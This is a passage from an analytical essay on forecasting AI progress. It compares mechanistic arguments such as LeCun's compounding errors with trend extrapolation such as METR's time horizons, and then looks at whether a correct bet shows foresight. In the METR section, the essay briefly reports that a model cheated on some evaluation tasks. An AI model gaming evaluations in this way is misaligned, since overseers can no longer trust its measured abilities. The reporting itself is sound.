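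Whether errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and then makes an error on 10 per cent of its tokens, but makes no errors on the other nine questions. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but it gets 90 per cent of its 100-token answers right, instead of the 37 per cent it would get if errors were independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that LeCun's formula is a loose bound for models that can look back at what they have written. It cites the fact that taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy, and argues that this is incompatible with uniformly compounding errors. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because independent mistakes could scatter across many wrong answers and leave the right one as the most common.

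LeCun's formula can overestimate accuracy as well as underestimate it, because dependence between steps can also make errors more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on long, repetitive tasks with one correct output. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short sequences, but past a certain length it fell faster than the formula predicts. Earlier steps seemed to raise the error rate of later ones.

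The last condition is that a model never recovers. As an illustration, not a measurement, suppose a correct state goes wrong with probability $e = 0.01$ at each step, and a wrong state returns to being correct with probability $r = 0.1$. In the long run, the share of correct states is

$$\frac{r}{r+e} = \frac{0.10}{0.11} \approx 91\%$$

After 1,000 steps the system is still right about 91 per cent of the time, although it has almost certainly made a mistake along the way. This is good enough for a calculation in which only the final answer matters, but not for a task in which an early mistake could delete the user's files.

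Some recent theory assumes that models can't recover from their errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures errors so that later tokens can never bring an answer closer to the correct one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats an early error as one a model cannot roll back by itself, and proposes "erasable" reinforcement learning as a remedy. An ordinary model can't delete a token, but it can write that the previous line was wrong and redo the calculation, as a person does when thinking aloud.

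Reasoning models do this routinely and tend to do better when they work for longer, whereas the formula implies that longer outputs are worse. The formula describes one way a model can fail, but it poorly predicted what builders could get from autoregressive models.

### Failure rates in AI agents

A similar curve does appear when AI agents attempt long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task that AI systems can complete. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person fitted the data reasonably well. Under this model, an agent's chance of success has a half-life, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour one.

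This model predicts that the task length for 80 per cent success is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the length for 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length for 50 per cent was 59 minutes, so the prediction for 80 per cent is 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He called the results "merely suggestive" and said nobody knew whether they applied to other kinds of task.

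In February 2026 he changed his mind. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allows the failure rate to change during a task. If $T$ is the task length for 50 per cent success, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k}$$

A constant failure rate means $k = 1$. Hamilton estimated that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as $T$, an agent with $k = 0.6$ has about a 20 per cent chance of success, instead of the 6 per cent that a constant rate implies. A person with the same $T$ has about a 31 per cent chance.

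This counts against the simplest form of compounding error, but it doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty would also make the failure rate seem to fall. His curves measure task length in minutes of human work, so they don't show LeCun's error rate per token.

### LeCun's dated forecasts

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said the current kind of language model had a "shelf life" of three to five years. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes his stronger claim that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use such models, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". The phrase "in their right mind" recalls a 1995 bet about neural networks that Vapnik lost and LeCun witnessed.

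The forecast has a deadline, which makes it more useful than most criticism of language models. It was partly about LeCun's own research, since he said that a new kind of system would appear in three to five years if his group's plan succeeded. At Davos a year later, he repeated the underlying claim that training language models, or training on text only, would never produce human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). By then he had a new company that aimed to learn world models from video, so he had a commercial interest in being right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put human-level AI five to ten years away, had the opposite interest. In April 2026 LeCun told Brown University (2026) that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence.

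| Date | LeCun's claim | Deadline | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model will learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | None | Refuted by 2023 |
| March 2024 | Systems that plan their answers will have a blueprint "extremely different" from autoregressive models | "The next few years" | Wrong so far about the blueprint |
| January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 | Open, likely to hold |
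| January 2025 | Nobody sensible will use language models as the central component | January 2030 | Open |
| January 2026 | Language models or text alone will never give human-level AI | None | Open |
| April 2026 | At best, a convincing path to human-level AI within five years | April 2031 | Open |

LeCun's March 2024 forecast deserves more credit than it gets in the table. He complained that a language model spends the same computation on every token, however hard the question is, and said that many people were working on systems that would plan and reason. He was right about what was needed, but he expected it to require a different design. Six months later, OpenAI previewed o1, which gets its extra computation by writing more tokens. LeCun had implied that this was possible when he said that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens.

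### Sutton's objection and the AAAI survey

Richard Sutton also thinks language models are a dead end, though he recommends a different alternative. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He said it has no goal in the outside world and does not learn from the results of its actions while in use. He expected such models to reach the limits of human data and then lose to systems that learn from experience, but gave no date.

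Many people had cited Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to argue for scaling language models. Sutton was not sure that the models were an example of the lesson, because they use a great deal of computation but also depend on a great deal of human knowledge.

Sutton's recommendation conflicts with LeCun's. In 2022 LeCun said that reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, would become "either obsolete or useless or easy" once machines could learn predictive world models. Both men think machines must learn from the world, but their agreement about language models gives little support to the alternative either of them proposes.

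Patel replied that imitation and experience can be successive stages. A network that starts with random weights will almost never produce a correct proof, so rewarding correct proofs teaches it almost nothing. A network that has already read mathematics sometimes succeeds and can improve from there. Andrej Karpathy similarly compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution, since animals don't start from nothing either. These replies explain well why reinforcement learning has worked on pretrained models, but they don't address the complaint that a model stops learning when people start using it.

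A March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. In the survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

The result depends on how respondents interpreted "current approaches". Someone who expected success from larger models with better reinforcement learning and memory could have answered either way. The respondents also chose to take part, and reasoning models had been available for only about six months when the report came out. The survey is good evidence that LeCun's scepticism was not unusual, but it can't show whether he is right.

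### Results in mathematics and unfamiliar games

Adam Brown of Google DeepMind disputed this claim in a debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he pointed to models that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and saw no sign of saturation. LeCun answered that language models had superhuman knowledge of text but lacked a basic understanding of physical reality.

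Later results in mathematics support Brown on the narrower question of whether progress would continue. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

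The first score comes from the original test, which had 50 problems, and the second from the corrected set of June 2026, which has 43. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, removing them would raise the first score only to about 9 per cent, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

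Mathematics is still a favourable subject for language models. LeCun had said at Davos that AI systems could already solve equations because symbols are discrete and therefore easy to predict. The FrontierMath result contradicts his statement that language models can't really reason, unless he doesn't count research mathematics as real reasoning. It isn't evidence either way on whether they can predict physical events, such as a mug falling.

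ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to his complaint. It puts a system into simple games without instructions, so the system has to act, see what happens, and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

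With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Only the standard score is directly comparable with the one from March, but the difference between the two harnesses suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of earlier events. Persistent memory was one of the four abilities that LeCun had found missing, and software around the model seems to have supplied part of it here.

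The games are small and discrete, unlike a kitchen, but a system that scores well on them has learned how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions. LeCun and Sutton both thought language models were badly suited to this kind of learning.

### Whether today's systems are what LeCun criticised

A defender of LeCun could say that Astra is no longer the kind of system he had in mind. It was trained with reinforcement learning to reach goals, it uses tools, and other software manages its memory. If he meant only that predicting text would not be enough, builders have accepted the point. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, accepted it in 2020.

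However, he also expected additions to language models to fail. At Davos he mentioned attempts to "bolt some warts" onto the models so that they could reason and plan, and said that those abilities would ultimately have to come from a different design. In 2024 he called adding vision to them a hack. The success of such additions therefore counts against him. The compounding-error argument also applies to any system that writes one token at a time, however it was trained, and as far as outsiders can tell the leading systems still work that way.

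The 2025 forecast allows for a future system that contains a language model, as long as the model isn't the central component. Judging the forecast in 2030 will require deciding what "central" means. A reasonable test is which component chooses what to do next. If that is still an autoregressive model pretrained mostly on text, the forecast has failed, even if the model can use a world model trained on video. If a world model does the planning and the language model only reports the result, LeCun was right.

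Many readers took LeCun's arguments to mean that progress would soon stall, which has not happened. LeCun himself was more careful, telling Fridman in 2024 that language models would make progress. But when Fridman objected that the same reasoning three years earlier would have ruled out their success so far, LeCun admitted that the benefits of scaling them up had surprised him. He had not predicted from his arguments how far the method would go, which is a reason to be cautious when he uses them to predict its limits.

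Yann LeCun's claim about human-level AI is still open, and high scores in mathematics or grid games can't settle it. In 2024 he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. A robot that did this in an unfamiliar kitchen, with a language model choosing its actions, would be strong evidence against him.

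## Extrapolating trends compared with reasoning about mechanisms

LeCun concluded from how language models work that they could never do certain things. Other forecasters have extrapolated measured trends instead. Enough forecasts with numbers and dates have come due since 2016 to compare the two approaches, though most of them come from large groups rather than famous builders.

### METR's time horizon

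The most debated curve since 2025 comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one scale, the length of task each can complete. The 170 tasks, which Ord later reanalysed, were mostly in software and machine learning. One task, picking out which of four files is a script, takes a person about three seconds, while another, making a program for testing trades run much faster, takes eight hours. For most tasks, the length is the average time taken by the skilled professionals who succeeded. Each model tried every task about eight times.

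A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. If $h$ is the horizon, Kwa and colleagues' formula for the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes. It is also not a length of work that anyone can safely hand over, since the model fails half the time. The lengths at which models succeeded 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter.

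GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Over those six years the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to 167 hours, a month of human work, and got a central date of mid-2029. They noted that the models of 2024 and 2025 had improved faster, and that extending the faster trend would put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. But they had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven models.

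### How the extrapolation did in its first year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At one doubling every 207 days, the best horizon should by then have been

$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes, nearly four times as long. Between these two models the horizon doubled about every 97 days. Even the fast end of the confidence interval, 166 days, gives only 4.2 hours.

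The extrapolation was right about the direction of progress but much too low on its speed. It was still more accurate than predicting that the horizon would stay at an hour, which was wrong by a factor of twelve.

Some of the gap comes from changes to the test. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The doubling time since the start of 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, and the doubling time since the start of 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one, although the models were mostly the same.

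The 12-hour figure is also fragile. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) reported that Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes if one counts only the tasks that METR has kept private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model's high scores on them looked genuine. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. If one assumes that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon drops from 12 hours to 9. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50 per cent line at a longer task length.

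Even so, the 207-day forecast fails, because 7 hours is still more than twice 3.2 hours. But a single measurement is too uncertain to rely on. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a January note (METR, 2026) that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He trusted the long-run slope more than any single measurement.

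After February the models outran the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks:

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
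|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Continuing the 207-day trend to late June gives about five hours, at the bottom of the lowest range.

In November METR extended the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than the original ones and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

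### What researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022

Surveys mostly record judgement rather than calculation. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 of them answered. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The only milestone to miss their 90 per cent confidence range was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still could not do.

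He was particularly impressed that they had picked 2023 for high-school history essays, which was exactly right. The survey's own paper combined the answers differently and gave 2026, so that success depends partly on the method of combining them.

The survey was also less reliable for particular areas of AI than the near balance between early and late errors suggests. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers had expected game playing and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language and programming to advance more slowly. A company that had used the survey to choose between household robots and language models would have invested in the wrong one.

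Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different people. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected, eight of them outside the 90 per cent range, and none arrived later. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five of the milestones, which the researchers had put four to ten years away. They also gave future dates for things that had already happened. For example, their median forecast for when a program would beat champion poker players was 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

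Alexander suggests that many respondents answered by how hard a task sounded, so that a moderately hard task seemed five or ten years away whenever they were asked. If every respondent had done this, all the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys. If they had held firm views about dates, the predictions would not have moved without new evidence. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

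The answers about human-level AI support his suspicion. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138. Researchers who had a worked-out argument about how AI would develop, or who were extending a trend, should not have given dates 77 years later because the wording changed from "task" to "occupation".

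### Forecasters who competed for accuracy

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament with prize money on Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts. The questions covered events between six months and more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. On his scale, spreading one's bets evenly over all the possible answers earns zero. The combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all similar questions on the site.

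Prieto found no overall bias, but again this was because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He suspects that some of these questions are not very informative about AI. The supercomputer questions, for example, mostly concerned machines that run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips.

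The 421 people in a later survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, did better at forecasting the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in careers connected with AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
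| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

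These benchmark forecasts were good. Nearly every score rose a great deal, and the median forecast was close for most of them. The respondents' written reasons show what went wrong on Cybench, the worst miss among the benchmarks. Some respondents only remarked that the test was hard and did not extrapolate from earlier benchmarks. Others argued that fear of scrutiny would make companies reluctant to publish high scores on breaking into computers. That mechanistic argument was sensible, but companies published the scores anyway.

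Extrapolation failed to predict revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure they had been given was several months old, but even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same in this survey as people who expected them later. Predicting next year's benchmarks correctly is therefore weak evidence of being right over ten years. Someone can expect every test score to rise and still think the scores are a poor indicator of human-level AI.

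### Whether builders beat outsiders

Builders and outsiders have seldom answered the same questions, and when they have, neither group has been consistently more accurate. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, predicted AI test scores for June 2022. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected a rise from 44 to 57 per cent, but the actual score was 68. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been lower than theirs, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less.

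A year later Steinhardt tried again, and the results for July 2023 fell well within his range. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and superforecasters. Steinhardt thought the machine learning researchers in the tournament forecast both tests reasonably well, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The researchers may have done better because they had just watched the scores jump and knew why.

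That knowledge did not help them predict training costs. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, but Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train.

Academics and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more once the academics had corrected their forecasts. People at the leading AI companies have tended to expect AI to take over jobs sooner than it does, as Amodei did with programming. They know more about new models than outsiders do, but they also see more of how the models are used in their own offices, where using them is easiest.

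Outsiders who doubt the companies' forecasts can still underestimate the pace of progress. In November 2026 METR published the results of an investigation conducted inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the work. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt had been right to doubt Amodei's forecast about code, but Zvi notes that he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's evidence is hard to check because, before publication, Anthropic removed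 most of what METR considered most useful.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. *AI 2027* presents a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and progress then becomes extremely fast. It combines a trend (METR's time horizons) with a mechanism (AI that helps build better AI faster), so it is a good test of using both.

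Assessments of the scenario so far differ. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, checked its predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Based on METR's findings about Anthropic, Zvi judges that the acceleration of research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is far behind. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he finds that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than the scenario or METR's curve implies. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicted.

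Zvi and Naam can both be right, because METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns well-defined tasks and Naam argues that most real research isn't made up of them. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

The main event of the scenario is still to come, and its date depends heavily on one assumption. The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10 per cent less time than its predecessor. All the doublings together then take

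$$\frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a machine that could do anything a person can do would have no longest task. With a constant four-month doubling, the horizon would grow only about a thousandfold in the same time. Yet after three doublings the two forecasts differ by just five weeks, which is far too little for METR's measurements to detect. Kwa noted in January 2026 that changing this one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model moves its date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

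### How extrapolation goes wrong

A trend continues only while something keeps driving it. Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months once companies could no longer increase their spending fast enough. Recent forecasts have more often erred by missing a driver that grew stronger. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automating AI research would probably speed up their trend, but their 207-day trend line did not include this effect because it was almost absent from their data.

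More data does not always make an extrapolation more accurate. The paper *Think Fast* used results from 2019 to April 2026 to estimate models' time horizon, meaning how long a task they could do, without writing out intermediate steps. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly the whole test, but even at 8 minutes, the low end of the paper's wider range, Astra would have passed the 7-minute mark more than a year earlier than forecast.

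The measure can also diverge from what people care about. METR's older tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, so they are the kind of task where reinforcement learning helps most. When METR applied its method to using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

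Even within software, equal steps along the curve may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they argue that nobody knows whether difficulty will rise steeply or stay flat around month-long tasks, since METR's tasks at that time stopped at 30 hours.

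### How mechanistic arguments go wrong

Arguments about mechanisms usually fail in a different way. They describe a method accurately, and then somebody changes the method. Minsky and Papert's theorems do not cover networks that learn their own detectors, and the compounding-error argument holds for a model that never recovers from a mistake. Kwa and colleagues found evidence on that condition when they read samples of failed attempts. Repeating an action that didn't work accounted for 12 of 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1 a year later. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the change is large. Training could improve what the argument treats as a fixed property of language models.

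"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. It concluded that if the trend continued, the field would need better algorithms and not just larger models. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent on MATH in 2022. It was a very large model, but it had also trained on a great deal of mathematical writing, wrote out its working, and gave the most common of many attempted answers. The paper's forecast held because it was limited to what larger models could achieve without better methods. People who took it as a reason to expect low scores had assumed that nobody would try other methods.

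### Whether the successful forecasts used both

Some successful forecasts combined a measured curve with a reason to expect it to continue, but that combination was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Fei-Fei Li had a small trend of her own and a reason why varied images should help. Moravec had both a trend and a reason in 1976 but was badly wrong about the price of computing. The biological anchors model also had both, but one of its growth rates was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues successfully forecast GPT-3's loss from a curve alone, with no accepted theory of why it had that shape.

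Whether a forecaster reasons about mechanisms matters less than which mechanisms they reason about. Moravec reasoned carefully about the brain, but his forecast for 1986 depended on the price of chips, for which he had only a recent trend. The critics who doubted that spending on training runs could keep rising so fast had looked at what drove the growth in compute. They were right about compute but not about progress, which had other drivers too.

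The best argument for extrapolation is its record against forecasters who saw reasons to depart from the trend. Those who judged Cybench by how hard it looked, or who expected a shortage of training text to stall progress, would have been more accurate if they had extended the existing trend. Extrapolation is also easy to score, and an outsider can do it about as well as a builder. When it has failed on benchmarks in recent years, it has usually underestimated progress.

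However, extrapolation requires choosing a curve, and the data alone don't determine which one. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of one month. At the long-run doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would reach one month in April 2028; at the recent doubling time of 97 days, it would do so in February 2027. Choosing between the two requires a view on what caused the acceleration and whether it will last, which is a question about mechanisms.

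Extrapolating trends has a better record than reasoning about mechanisms when the quantity is already measured and the forecast looks only a year or two ahead. But many of the most important questions have no trend to extrapolate. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. With no successes to extrapolate from, a forecast of when models will do this task well has to start from an explanation of how they could learn to.

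## Whether a correct bet shows foresight

When there is no trend to extend, people tend to trust whoever was right last time. Geoffrey Hinton's views on jobs and Ilya Sutskever's views on pretraining attracted attention largely because both men had backed neural networks early. But builders have backed many methods since the 1950s, and people mostly remember those whose methods worked. If enough people bet on different methods, someone will be right even without foresight.

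Jerker Denrell, who studies how people learn from experience, uses the term "undersampling of failure" for looking at successes but too few failures. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), he asked some experts on business "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. They said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

### How much one success is worth

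Suppose that 1,000 builders each back a method. A hundred of them have real skill, which gives them a 60 per cent chance of backing one that works. The other 900 have a 20 per cent chance. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) On average 60 skilled builders and 180 others will succeed, so the probability that a successful builder is skilled is

$$\frac{60}{60+180} = 25\%$$

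That is higher than the 10 per cent we started with, but three out of four winners were just lucky. If all the winners make a second, independent bet, 36 skilled builders and 36 others will succeed again, and the probability that a repeat winner is skilled rises to 50 per cent. A third success would raise it to 75 per cent.

Failures also change the odds that a builder is skilled. In this example, each success multiplies those odds by 3 (60/20), and each failure halves them (40/80). A builder with one success and one failure has a 14 per cent chance of being skilled, barely higher than a builder with no record.

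The calculation also assumes that we know about every bet. Suppose somebody makes five forecasts and people remember only that one came true. An unskilled forecaster will get at least one of five right 67 per cent of the time, and a skilled one 99 per cent of the time. Hearing about the success therefore raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled only from 10 to 14 per cent.

Two bets are independent if the second could easily have failed even though the first succeeded. Someone who bet in 1995 that neural networks would read cheques and in 2005 that they would recognise faces made much the same bet twice.

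### Which builders have been right twice

Sutskever is a strong candidate for having shown foresight. He helped build AlexNet, said in 2014 that big networks trained on big datasets would succeed, and said in 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. The first two successes came from one belief. The 2024 forecast went against that belief, so it is more independent. But it had no date, and news reports had described disappointing pretraining results a month earlier, so his record amounts to somewhere between one and two independent successes.

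Hans Moravec may have a better claim to foresight. His 1988 forecast of supercomputer power did well, and so did his separate 1998 forecast that learning would become more important. But his 1976 forecast of the price of computing was badly wrong, and the household robots he predicted had not arrived by 2010. If each of these counts as a bet like those in the example, his two successes and two failures imply a 20 per cent chance that he is skilled.

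The others have weaker claims to foresight. Dario Amodei was right that more compute would improve language models, but his separate forecast of how much code AI would write was too early. Hinton was right about neural networks but wrong about radiologists. Yann LeCun was right about networks with many layers, and his other bet, that language models will not lead to human-level AI, is still unresolved. Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast was wrong, though he was right to doubt expert systems in 1984.

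So no builder discussed here has two clearly independent successes, both recorded beforehand, without a comparable failure. This is only weak evidence that none of them has skill, because they had few chances to show it. Neural networks took more than fifty years to go from the perceptron to AlexNet, and few people can make two bets that long.

### When a bold success is a bad sign

The example assumed that a success is always at least some evidence of skill. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts that professional economists gave the *Wall Street Journal*.

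The newspaper data covered interest rates and inflation over three years. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six in all, had the worst accuracy overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, who foresaw high inflation when most of his colleagues did not. He credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

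NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme outcomes are rare, people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single signal often do.

A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose outcomes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the signal, because half of the signal's variance is noise. A forecaster who takes the signal at face value has twice the average squared error of one who halves it. But when the outcome is 2.5, which is very high, the first forecaster predicts a value above 2 about 69 per cent of the time, and the second only 7 per cent of the time. Judging them on that event alone would usually favour the worse forecaster.

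The same thing can happen with bets on methods. Suppose skilled builders back an unpopular method 5 per cent of the time and unskilled builders do so 30 per cent of the time, while their chances of being right are still 60 and 20 per cent. A skilled builder then has a 3 per cent chance of a bold success, and an unskilled one has a 6 per cent chance. If all we know about a builder is that they had a bold success, the probability that they are skilled falls from 10 to about 5 per cent.

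There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the newspaper data. Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, complains that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It reports that Denrell and Fang defined an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average forecast, and found a correlation of 0.53 between correctly predicting such outcomes and average error. The blog considers this correlation partly built in, because people whose forecasts are often far from the average will both predict more extremes correctly and make bigger errors. This is a fair objection to treating the correlation as a surprise, but it does little to weaken the warning that such people exist and that others admire them for their hits.

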